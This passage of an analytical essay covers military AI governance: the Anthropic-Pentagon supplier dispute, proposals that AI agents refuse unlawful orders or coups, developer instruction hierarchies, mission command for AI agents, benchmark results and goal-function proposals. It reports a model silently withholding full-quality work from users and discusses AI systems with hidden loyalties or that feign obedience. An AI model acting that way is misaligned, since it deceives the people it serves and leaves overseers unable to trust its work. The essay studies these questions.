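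Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and neither court gave Anthropic a right to sell to it on Anthropic's own terms. The judges disagreed about how far the Pentagon may go in punishing a supplier it rejects. Neither court decided whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

### Elected authority and the supplier's judgement

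The government's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. In the supply road example, suppose the government lawfully decides that drones may defend convoys without approval for each shot, because the enemy keeps jamming the radio. If the software company's terms forbid this, its executives have in effect rewritten the rules of engagement. The appeals court's majority held that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

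Commanders also need to know before an operation what their systems will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could phone the company for an exception to one of its restrictions. A phone call might work for a surveillance programme that takes months to plan, but it would be useless on a ship with a missile already on its way.

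A commercial case from June 2026 lends some support to the fear of hidden limits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling users when it did so, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model. After protests, it reversed the policy and began passing such requests to an older model, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The case shows that a developer can train a model to withhold work without telling the person who asked for it, but it can't justify Hegseth's decision because it came after the March designation and did not involve Claude Gov.

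Anthropic's best argument is that a product may be unable to handle a lawful use, and that its maker should say so. The law of war can permit an attack on an armoured column even if a model can't tell the column from a line of tractors. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from knowing how Claude behaves and fails, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

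He also offered to help the department move to another supplier, which makes "veto" a poor description of what Anthropic wanted. If a company withdraws, the government can still buy the same function elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. "Veto" would fit better if only one company could do the work, or if a company withdrew during a war before anyone could replace it. The government can reduce that danger by keeping several suppliers. A White House memorandum told the department to speed up the adoption of models from multiple vendors, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

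The reliability argument should no longer apply once tests show that a model is good enough, and the department can run those tests itself. But Anthropic also said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and better test results would not resolve that objection. A company is entitled to act on such values by declining a contract, though they give it no special knowledge of how a government should fight.

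Signing the contract with its "any lawful use" clause would have given the department permission to ask, but it would not have changed how the model responds. Like any rival's model, Claude would still have had the priorities it learned in training. Lin noted that language models can depart from their trainers' goals or reproduce mistaken judgements from their data. Even under Hegseth's ban on ideological tuning, someone has to decide what counts as a truthful answer and train the model to give it.

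The government has the better claim to decide which lawful missions its forces carry out, and the developer to say what its model can do reliably. These claims conflict much less if the developer discloses every restriction before delivery and the department tests for any it missed. Commanders would then at least know about a limit before depending on the system.

### Whether a system should refuse an unlawful order

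"Any lawful use" depends on somebody checking whether a use is lawful. Every soldier is supposed to do this, because soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders. Suppose a commander believes that a village on the supply road is sheltering enemy fighters, and orders the AI agent to cancel the village's food deliveries until the villagers hand the fighters over. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime, and a lieutenant should refuse the order. An agent that simply obeys could cancel the deliveries within seconds.

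In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should refuse unlawful orders. They want agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Older proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can now read and apply ordinary legal texts. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does with companies. An agent that refused only unlawful orders would not breach an "any lawful use" contract.

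An order's lawfulness can be hard to judge because it often depends on facts and motives. Cancelling the village's deliveries for one night because of an ambush warning would be lawful. A commander who wanted to starve the village could give the agent that same reason, and an enemy could feed it false reports to make a lawful order look criminal. The law may also be unclear. Within a month, federal judges reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic under two similar statutes, and the three who considered the same statute split 2–1. An agent that refused every order of doubtful legality would be useless in a war. A rule to refuse only clearly criminal orders, like the one for soldiers, would avoid many of these cases, but an agent following it would still miss a plausible lie.

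*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives a further reason for refusal. People who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems do that work and obey whoever is in charge, a small group could seize power without many of those people. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, where someone trains a system to serve a hidden master, and of a few leaders having sole access to the most capable systems. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control access.

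This argument applies even before robots can occupy a capital. A plot also needs people to plan movements, draft orders and watch for opposition, and software agents may take over that work much sooner. Refusal would be only a partial safeguard, because plotters could use a system without the rule, remove the rule, or divide the plan into tasks that each look innocent. Plotters can divide work among people too, but a clerk may work out what the tasks add up to and tell someone.

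The main objection to a refusal rule is that it gives power to whoever writes it. If the developer writes it, company staff can decide which government orders the army's software will carry out, which is close to what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. If the defence ministry writes it instead, a minister planning a coup can change it beforehand. A hidden rule would be worse, because nobody else could object to it.

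Tying an agent's refusals to existing law limits the developer's authority over them, because legislators wrote the law and courts can correct a bad reading of it. Nobody outside the company can overrule a developer's private values. The developer still chooses how to train the model to apply the law, so outsiders would need to see the rule and test it. A legislature could also require that neither the ministry nor the company can change the rule alone. Refusing openly also leaves the decision with people. If the agent openly declines to cancel the village's food, the commander can appeal to a superior or give the job to a person, who can also refuse. None of them could make that decision if the agent pretended to obey and secretly sent the trucks anyway.

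### How developers rank people who give instructions

AI companies already tell their models whose instructions take priority. Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to train Claude's character and values, lists three sources of instructions: Anthropic, "operators" and users. An operator here is a business that builds a product with Claude, not the soldier using it. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict, since users keep some protections that operators can't remove. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set a stricter chain of command, from OpenAI's own rules to developers to users. A "developer" is likewise the customer who builds a product, not OpenAI.

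| Priority | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | In a military system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Anthropic | OpenAI's rules | The AI company |
| Middle | Operator | Developer | The integrator |
| Lowest | User | User | Whoever is typing, from clerk to general |

Although Anthropic has the top place, its constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This rule is close to the safeguard that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want, but it also illustrates the objection to that safeguard, because a private company wrote the rule and can revise it.

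It is unclear how far Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec cover military versions of their models. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the priorities of Claude Gov, a specialised model, may differ from the published ones. The Model Spec states some prohibitions for all uses of OpenAI's models, including one on mass surveillance, but has no separate ranking for armed forces. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". The public can't easily check whether he is right because the training and tests of the military versions are secret.

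Neither ranking includes a legislature, a defence minister or a battalion commander. By default, a general and a clerk typing to the same model are both users, and the integrator's instructions outrank theirs. Unless the integrator writes the military chain of command into the system, the model has no reliable way to determine that a brigade commander can overrule a captain, or that only the brigade commander can approve an air strike.

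## Giving an AI system a commander's intent

A model that can distinguish a brigade commander from a captain must still infer what the brigade commander wants. Armies have long had this problem with human subordinates, and they usually address it through mission command, which leaves the method to the subordinate.

The Pentagon now wants to command machines in the same way. In January 2026 it launched a $100 million competition for software that can turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by groups of drones and other uncrewed vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads one of the offices behind it, told Defense One that commanders should use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

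### Why armies leave the method open

Prussia reformed its army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that an officer in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could react sooner to a threat or a brief opportunity. After decades of debate, and wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote mission command into its 1888 regulations. The Germans called it *Auftragstaktik*, and the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the American version to it.

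Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought detailed plans lost their value once an army met the main enemy force, because every major encounter created a new situation. He also thought a general who kept intervening took over other people's work and ended up with too much for one person to do.

The American manual gives an example from the Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources, but left him "free to execute it in [his] own way". Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan. Sherman replied six days later with his plan and explained that it would support Grant's by keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant's other forces.

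Grant could write so little because he and Sherman already had a great deal in common. The manual lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Shared understanding comes largely from common training, doctrine and vocabulary. *Disciplined initiative* is the duty to act within the commander's intent when an order no longer fits the situation. Subordinates are more willing to do this if they trust the commander to support them afterwards. The commander accepts the risk that some of the subordinates' decisions will go wrong, and stays responsible for all of them.

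Commanders also vary how much freedom they give. Several units crossing a river together need close timing, so a headquarters controls them tightly, whereas in a pursuit it leaves more decisions to the officers on the spot. The manual also tells commanders to consider legal and ethical ambiguity. An army could likewise vary an AI agent's freedom by task, letting it reroute trucks on its own but not decide which civilian cars to turn back.

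### From human control to human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with a standard based on mission command. It defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. Direct oversight requires time and a working radio link, and an enemy will try to deny the operator both. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the system chooses its actions within them.

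The two standards are closer than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions don't require anyone to watch a system continuously, and Wood also locates control in the limits people set beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues add the claim that machines can meet most of the principles of mission command. Their table revises a 2020 assessment that Robert Bunker wrote for the Association of the United States Army.

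| Principle | Can a machine meet it? (Bunker) | Revised answer (Hepworth and colleagues) | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | People can have confidence in a machine, but it can't trust them back |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | It can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Goals and limits can guide its planning |
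| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can give it an end state without a method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | It can solve local problems that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

The last row is doubtful. A vehicle that calculates a 10% chance of detection hasn't accepted a risk, because the people who sent it and the people riding in it bear that risk. The revised table also omits competence, which the US Army treats as the basis of mission command and which is the easiest of the seven principles to test.

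The four changed answers are based on a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but enemy air defences make evacuation by helicopter too dangerous. The commander gives the vehicle a spoken order to take the soldier to a field hospital. The order includes priorities, limits and the desired end state.

The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but crosses open ground, another runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and puts concealment ahead of speed. If the vehicle's exposure rises above normal limits, it must report back. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main limits back to the commander.

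On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the trip, which is within the vehicle's authority, and it tells the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only way round adds 7%, so the vehicle reports the detour and asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It sends a second message saying it is going ahead, and takes the detour. The commander receives the news during the detour and approves.

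Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, since a good lieutenant might have done the same. But the order is less clear than they suggest. "Notify me" could mean "tell me" or "ask me first", and the order doesn't cover a lost link. It also doesn't specify whether delays are cumulative. With the earlier slowdown, the total delay is 9–10%, or about six minutes on an hour's drive.

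If the vehicle may exceed the 5% limit whenever the radio fails, the limit is a default it can override rather than a constraint, and the commander should know that before the vehicle leaves. The vehicle's initiative also happens to work out in this story. If the detour had been mined and the commander had just learned of it, the same initiative could have killed the patient, who was stable when the vehicle decided not to wait.

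A better order would say what to do when contact fails, such as waiting five minutes and then taking any detour that adds less than 10%. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed something similar. Her "advance control directives" set out what a system may do in various situations, and are modelled on the instructions patients leave for their doctors. The default for weapons should be much stricter. *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2021) notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive required safeguards against attacks on targets that no person had approved, especially after a loss of communications.

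### What a machine has to be told

Even people often misread a commander's intent. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck. Battalion commanders wrote orders, and their company commanders then received reports of unexpected events. In one report, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the larger aim. In the other, the company had finished early and had to decide what to do next.

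The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, and 6 of those 17 turned out to be poor matches. How long a pair had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant. A machine that sometimes misreads intent is therefore not necessarily worse than a captain, but an army can't assume that either will understand a commander's intent from a clear paragraph alone.

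Holder distinguishes explicit intent, which people put into orders and procedures, from implicit intent, which comes from shared experience, values and habits. The less implicit intent a team shares, the more it has to spell out. A robot has no years in the regiment to draw on, so Holder lists what it should receive along with the intent:

- the task and its purpose
- a map grid that it shares with the soldiers
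- the rules of engagement and other limits from above
- the relevant parts of the plan, including its timing
- the positions of friendly forces, enemies and bystanders
- standing priorities that apply on any mission, such as helping casualties.

No list will cover every mission, and a longer one means more work for the soldiers. If briefing the robot takes longer than doing the job, they won't use it.

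Suppose a commander on the supply road gives an AI agent this intent: "Get the food convoy to the town by dawn, so that people there can eat this week. Avoid enemy fire on the way, and have all twelve trucks back at the depot by noon." The order includes a purpose, a method and an end state, but a lieutenant would still add several conditions.

| Unstated condition | How the lieutenant knows it | What the agent would need |
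|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses civilians as cover. | Training in the law of war | A constraint, and a way to recognise civilian traffic |
| Tomorrow's convoy needs fuel too. | The battalion's routine | The depot's stocks and the week's schedule |
| Wounded people on the road get help. | Army custom | A ranking of standing priorities |
| The food reaches the residents, not just the town square. | The purpose in the order | A contact who can unload and distribute it |
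| The trucks turn back if the enemy takes the town. | Common sense | Live reports, and a rule for abandoning the mission |

Now suppose the enemy never fires on the buses that bring families home to the town at night. The agent schedules the trucks to drive between the buses. The food arrives at 5 a.m. without a shot fired, and all twelve trucks are back by 11. The plan satisfies every word of the intent, but it uses families as a shield and may lead the enemy to start shooting at buses.

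The commander could add a sentence about civilians, but the agent might then take a long detour that uses fuel needed for tomorrow, which the order still doesn't mention. A 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues, described in Holder's review, suggests a better way to write such orders. It compared intent statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities for choosing between them, such as risk and cost. People who received priorities agreed more on what the commander meant and adapted better. For the convoy, "the safety of civilians comes before arriving on time" would rule out far more bad plans than a ban on driving near buses. The agent would still have to recognise when a plan endangers civilians.

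Holder also describes seven types of behaviour that people might call following intent, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Carrying out a basic command, such as going to a waypoint.
2. Resolving a vague reference, such as "behind the parked car".
3. Meeting a condition, such as going somewhere undetected.
4. Turning a goal into tasks, such as clearing a route before a unit departs.
5. Changing the task when the situation changes.
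6. Taking instructions from several people.
7. Working for long periods without human input.

According to Holder, only the fourth type and beyond test intent, because the earlier types don't require the robot to go beyond its orders. The convoy agent needs at least the fourth and fifth types, while a drone that correctly recognizes the command "go to the north bridge" has shown only the first.

### How far language models narrow the gap

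In 2017, Holder did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge in the near future and thought programmers would have to write the necessary parts as rules. In 2021, Vestner expected formal orders to become irrelevant for AI, because people would program its objectives and limits and adjust them during operations. Language models have changed both expectations. Commanders can give them orders in ordinary words, and the models have been trained on far more doctrine and military history than any lieutenant has read. Current models can explain why using civilians as cover is a war crime.

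That helps with the law and custom in the convoy example, but someone still has to give the model the figure for how much fuel is in the depot. The model also has to apply the information it has to a particular order without being asked. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for planning software, similarly distinguishes the tasks that a higher headquarters has specified, which software can extract from the text of an order, from other necessary tasks, which the commander has to infer by judgement.

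*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do both. It tested *mission analysis*, the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a checklist of 1,257 items that good briefs should contain or avoid. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another AI model graded them.

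The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the required points stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that the models had to piece together from several facts, and 33% of those that they had to infer. The models were good at listing constraints (72%) and poor at identifying what the commander still needed to know (31%). Letting models reason for longer changed their scores only slightly, and sometimes lowered them.

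In one scenario, the United States uses a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians from their government. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the government's weaknesses and separately recommended publishing evidence of its killings. The model had all the facts it needed, but its brief never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government, which was the purpose of the commander's approach.

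About 60% of the missed points were omissions. The briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes on the checklist, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. On the supply road, that mistake could get a food convoy cancelled over a rumoured ambush. Separately, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence without explanation.

These scores don't show that models are worse than human staff, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison. Their four expert planners also often disagreed about whether a brief met an item, and the word limit lowered some scores. Still, every model scored lower on inferred points than on stated ones, which is the difference that matters most for commander's intent.

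Directing drones adds the problem of carrying out a plan. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six language models civilian missions in plain language and had them control ten simulated drones. Each model tried each mission ten times. In one mission, the drones had to spread out over a rectangle of land, with software to help plan their positions. GLM 4.7 succeeded all ten times and GPT-5.2 succeeded twice. GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but then failed to land them and switch off their motors, although its standing instructions covered how to end a mission safely.

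Without the planning software, GPT-5.2 succeeded ten times out of ten. But a run now passed if just one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle with no collisions, so this doesn't show that the model did better by itself. In a harder mission, where the drones had to fly into a star formation without colliding, the best model succeeded six times out of ten.

In the most telling mission, the models had to collect sensor readings from a field and turn on the water if the soil was too dry or the air too hot, according to exact thresholds. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four, even though the rule was explicit and they had nothing to infer. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to leave the water off when it was needed. Iannoli and colleagues found that planning tools and automatic reminders,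 such as one triggered when a model tries to finish with drones still in the air, made the system much more reliable. The models are now old, and current ones, such as the GPT-6 Astra tested in MA-Bench, may well fly the same missions better.

Some developers give the language model a smaller role. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a small model turns speech into a structured task and a conventional program assigns the drones. The model produced tasks reliably despite background noise and varied speech, which is useful evidence that a machine can recognize a spoken order correctly. However, the tests isolated the voice step, so they provide little evidence of whether it can fill in what the order leaves out.

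OpenAI's role in the Pentagon's drone competition is similarly narrow. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), which cites unnamed sources, OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones or choose targets. But translation can involve judgement. If a commander says "screen the convoy", either the language model or the program that receives its instructions must determine how far ahead the drones fly and what they do when they meet a bus.

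The most enthusiastic account is anecdotal. Since 2023, Nichols has run dozens of AI agents in a Maryland basement, on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers, to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. Nichols gives them a commander's intent, lets them choose how to pursue it, and reports that after some early failures they can receive it. This shows that one experienced officer finds the method workable, but Nichols gives no success rate and no comparison with ordinary instructions. A bad hardware purchase also does much less harm than a bad convoy plan.

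A standard safeguard for human teams is the *backbrief*, in which subordinates explain the plan in their own words before they start. Holder suggests using it with robots too. It should catch a misunderstanding over a word like "delay", because the commander can hear the wrong meaning. It is less likely to catch omissions, the most common failure in MA-Bench, because the commander hears no wrong statement to correct. If the convoy agent reports only that the trucks will travel "with existing traffic" and arrive at 5 a.m., a tired commander could easily approve the plan without asking whether the traffic includes the families' buses.

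## Stating the objective as a mathematical function

An order in words leaves the listener to judge how much a late convoy matters compared with a dangerous one. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that works for the Netherlands' defence ministry, want people to make such comparisons beforehand and express them mathematically. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argued that nobody can write a procedure for every failure and surprise a machine might meet, because there are too many combinations of situations and actions. They proposed that people instead give the machine a *goal function*, which scores outcomes by combining several weighted goals, and let it work out which action leads to the best score.

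### Who writes the function

Elands, Huizing and colleagues, also at TNO, start with the example of a self-driving car. Its goal function combines travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety, each with its own weight. The car takes the route with the best total, so it may choose a different road in heavy traffic even though nobody has changed the weights.

In their military version, the legislature writes an ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war and should apply to any operation. For a particular mission, the government and the military authorities add strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander combines these into a mission goal function, which must comply with the legislature's. The system then estimates the state of the world, predicts where each course of action would lead, and selects the one with the best score. It explains its choice to the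 commander, who can approve or veto it and can later abort the mission if the system performs far below expectations.

In the supply road example, parliament would decide how heavily harm to civilians counts against a military gain. The government would decide that the province must have food until spring, and the commander would decide how much tonight's delivery matters compared with saving fuel for tomorrow. Elands and colleagues would also let some rules be red lines that no score can outweigh.

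They think armed forces badly need this discipline, because commanders seldom quantify how an action contributes to a mission's aim. Staffs often count effort, such as sorties flown or bombs dropped, instead of effects. Software designers already make some of these judgments for commanders, since they decide which information a program uses to estimate collateral damage.

### Weights, averages and worst cases

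The simplest goal function is a weighted sum. For an outcome x, it is:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Each u measures how well the outcome meets one goal, each w is that goal's weight, and U is the outcome's *utility*, or total score. Since a system rarely knows which outcome will follow from an action a, it can calculate the action's *expected utility*, an average in which likelier outcomes count for more:

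EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) × U(x)

Here p(x | a) is the probability of outcome x if the system takes action a, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes.

Suppose the staff have two plans for a food convoy. Plan A uses the main road and delivers 100 tonnes, with 0.4 expected civilian casualties. Plan B uses a quieter road and delivers 80 tonnes, with 0.1 expected casualties. Utility is the number of tonnes delivered minus a weight w times the number of casualties.

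| Weight w | Plan A (100 − 0.4w) | Plan B (80 − 0.1w) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 78 | A |
| 50 | 80 | 75 | A |
| 67 | 73.2 | 73.3 | Almost a tie |
| 100 | 60 | 70 | B |

Plan A delivers 20 more tonnes and causes 0.3 more expected casualties, so it is preferred only if 0.3w is less than 20, which means a w below about 67. The weight w is measured in tonnes of food per casualty. Better data on roads and ambushes would improve the estimate of 0.4, but it couldn't settle whether w should be 50 or 100. Someone has to decide how much food the town should give up to spare one person on the road. Either choice could harm civilians, since 20 tonnes would feed 40,000 people for a day at half a kilogram each. An engineer who sets w to 50 because the resulting plans look sensible has made a moral decision that someone else should make.

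Elands and colleagues mention that a system can also compare plans by their worst outcomes. Suppose w is 100, plan A has a 10% chance of hurting four people, and plan B has a 1% chance of hurting ten. These risks give the same averages as before, so plan B still has the higher average score, 70 to 60. But if the food arrives either way, plan A's worst outcome scores −300 and plan B's scores −920. A system that guards against the worst outcome would rank plan A above plan B, but it would rank leaving the trucks in the depot above both, because that plan is certain to score zero.

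Averaging allows a small chance of disaster if the usual result is good enough. Guarding against the worst case ignores how unlikely the disaster is, so it can easily lead to doing nothing. Elands and colleagues do not choose between the two methods. In a real system the choice might look like a technical setting, but here it changes the plan just as w does.

A third plan, C, sends heavier trucks down the quiet road. It delivers 95 tonnes with 0.1 expected casualties, but the trucks will crack a bridge and close it for the winter. Plan C scores 95 − 0.1w, which beats plan B at every value of w and plan A at any w above about 17. No value of w accounts for the damage to the bridge, because the function has no term for it. Leaving an effect out has the same result as giving it a weight of zero, even if nobody decided that it was unimportant.

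### What the proposal promises

Elands and colleagues expect four main benefits. The public could scrutinise the ethical goal function, and campaign groups, allies and judges could object to its weights before a system acted on them. The function would also separate a system's aims from its methods. At present, manufacturers often write the aims into the same code that works out how to achieve them, which makes the aims hard to update and leaves programmers to choose them. With a separate function, a legislature could change what the system pursues without anyone rebuilding the planning code.

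The third benefit is a measurable link between each action and the mission's goals. The fourth is that legislators would settle ethical questions in advance, which would relieve commanders who now have to balance effectiveness against the law under time pressure. After an unlawful strike, a court could examine whether the fault lay in the goal functions, the commander's decisions or the manufacturer's software.

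Elands and colleagues acknowledge that research has yet to validate these claims. They planned to run experiments to infer people's weights from their choices, and to study whether such systems would be robust. Separating aims from methods suits a planner that searches for the highest score, but a language model contains no list of weights for a parliament to edit.

### Objections to a single score

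Some values may not fit on a common scale. *Fully Autonomous AI* distinguishes the fixed, measurable quantity that AI designers often call a goal from goals in a more abstract sense. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, another TNO group, acknowledges that people find it hard to put their values into words. Their first sense of right and wrong is often emotional, and it varies with the situation and their role in it. The group suggests using scenarios and virtual reality to help people work out what they value.

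An officer who picks plan A over plan B without naming a weight still makes the trade-off, acting as if w were below 67. Suppose the next night the same officer turns down 30 extra tonnes at the same additional risk, which implies a w above 100. The officer may be inconsistent, or may know that the town received a large delivery that morning. In the second case, the officer's judgement is sound and the function lacks a term for how hungry the town is.

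In *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, TNO researchers Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) address the problem of effects that nobody listed. They accept that any moral model only approximates reality. When a new risk appears, they say, people should add it to the function and to the system's model of the world if they can. If the function and the world model don't cover the situation, the human operator must take over.

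Their example is a United Nations compound in a civil war. Dozens of small drones carrying grenades are heading for it while refugees from a nearby village walk towards the gate. The commander launches a drone to film the scene, so that she can avoid shooting down drones above the refugees. Then she loses the video feed. She can keep firing and risk hitting refugees, stop firing and let the drones through, or switch the defences to automatic. The automatic mode won't attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses it, and it works for a while. Then refugees who have reached the compound report that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, and she has to decide whether to stop countering the drones and send her own drones to look.

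In this story the commander learns of the new threat because the refugees tell her. A system whose objective function had no term for rocket artillery could have gone on countering drones and scoring well. The TNO reply therefore works only if somebody notices the gap in time. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven see the strongest need for values set entirely in advance where attacks come too fast for human approval. An operator would hardly have time to take over in those cases.

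The operator may also hesitate to override the system's plan. In the original proposal, Elands and colleagues hold anyone who does so accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and that person may have to answer to judges. An operator who suspects that the function has missed something would risk a legal inquiry by acting on the suspicion, but could defend inaction by citing the score.

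A related objection is that people have to fix the weights before they know the situation. The system can still change its plan while w stays the same. If the risk of ambush on the main road doubles, plan A's score drops and the convoy may take the other route. But the importance of a goal can change too. Twenty tonnes matter far more to a town with one day's food left than to a town with a month's.

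Heijnen and colleagues propose repeated reviews at four levels (governance, design, development and operation) instead of setting the weights once and leaving them, so that experience in the field can lead to a new design or even a new law. But they class ethical goal functions among the slow forms of control, which take more than a day to affect a system's behaviour, so a review could correct next month's convoys but would come too late for tonight's. It would be better to write the hungry town's function so that the value of food depends on how much the town has left.

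If a government publishes the function, enemies can read it too. If insurgents knew that w was 100, they could herd villagers onto the main road until the system stopped using it. One risk of the technology that Heijnen and colleagues list is that enemies could anticipate an AI system's predictable behaviour. Elands and colleagues suggest that blockchain might prevent tampering with the ethical goal function, but it would not prevent anyone from reading it. A government could publish the principles and show the exact weights only to a parliamentary committee. That would make the function harder to exploit, but it would remove much of the public scrutiny that the proposal is meant to provide.

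### Commanders with conflicting objectives

Military officers often behave as though they already had a goal function. *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives* (Smith and Dodd, 2011) draws on simulated command exercises with serving and experienced British officers, the "autonomous agents" of the title. The officers' choices were broadly consistent with maximising expected utility. Some set of weights would explain what they chose, though they need not have calculated anything.

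The exception came when the immediate mission conflicted with the wider campaign and no option served both well. In such cases, the apparent rationality of even experienced commanders "often evaporates", according to the abstract of the published version of *Regulating Autonomous Agents Facing Conflicting Objectives*. Smith and Dodd warn that an officer may become hypervigilant or avoid deciding.

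They explain the difficulty with a function of two terms, U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂, where U₁ measures tactical success, U₂ measures strategic success, and the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to one. In their example, a battle group has to secure two districts of a city and evacuate vulnerable civilians from two others. Time is limited, and the commander must decide beforehand how to divide it.

Suppose a commander must divide time between two tasks that count equally. If delays are likely to be short, Smith and Dodd's model might give each task a 44% chance of success with half the time and a 64% chance with all of it. An even split is then best, because 44 plus 44 is more than 64. If delays are likely to be long, those chances might be 4% and 11%. An even split is then the worst choice, and the commander should give all the time to one task. A tiny difference in the tasks' weights determines which one,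 so two officers with similar training and information might do opposite things, one attacking while the other retreats.

Headquarters can reduce this risk by allowing enough time for both tasks and by making clear that one depends on the other. If securing the districts (U₁) counts for nothing until the civilians are out (U₂), the function becomes U = k₁U₁U₂ + k₂U₂, and the best plan is always to finish the evacuation first. The function for a food convoy should likewise multiply tonnes delivered by distribution instead of adding them, because 100 tonnes in the town square are worth little if none reach the residents.

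The finding supports TNO's wish to settle hard conflicts in advance, since commanders are least reliable when they face such conflicts under pressure. Pressure would not affect a machine with the same objectives, but its choice would still switch abruptly. It would send the convoy down the main road if w were 66 and down the quiet road if w were 68, and nobody could justify w precisely enough to say which road was right.

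### Rewards that shape behaviour in training

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to collect more of a numerical *reward* over time. The result is a *policy*, usually a neural network, that chooses an action for each situation. TNO's planner would use its goal function every time it chose a plan, whereas the reward ordinarily shapes a policy only during training. If parliament raised w from 50 to 100, the planner could use the new value at once, but the policy would normally need more training.

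Air combat is an example of how much the details of a reward matter. In 2019 and 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. The trials were preparation for a larger programme that ended with live flights of full-size aircraft.

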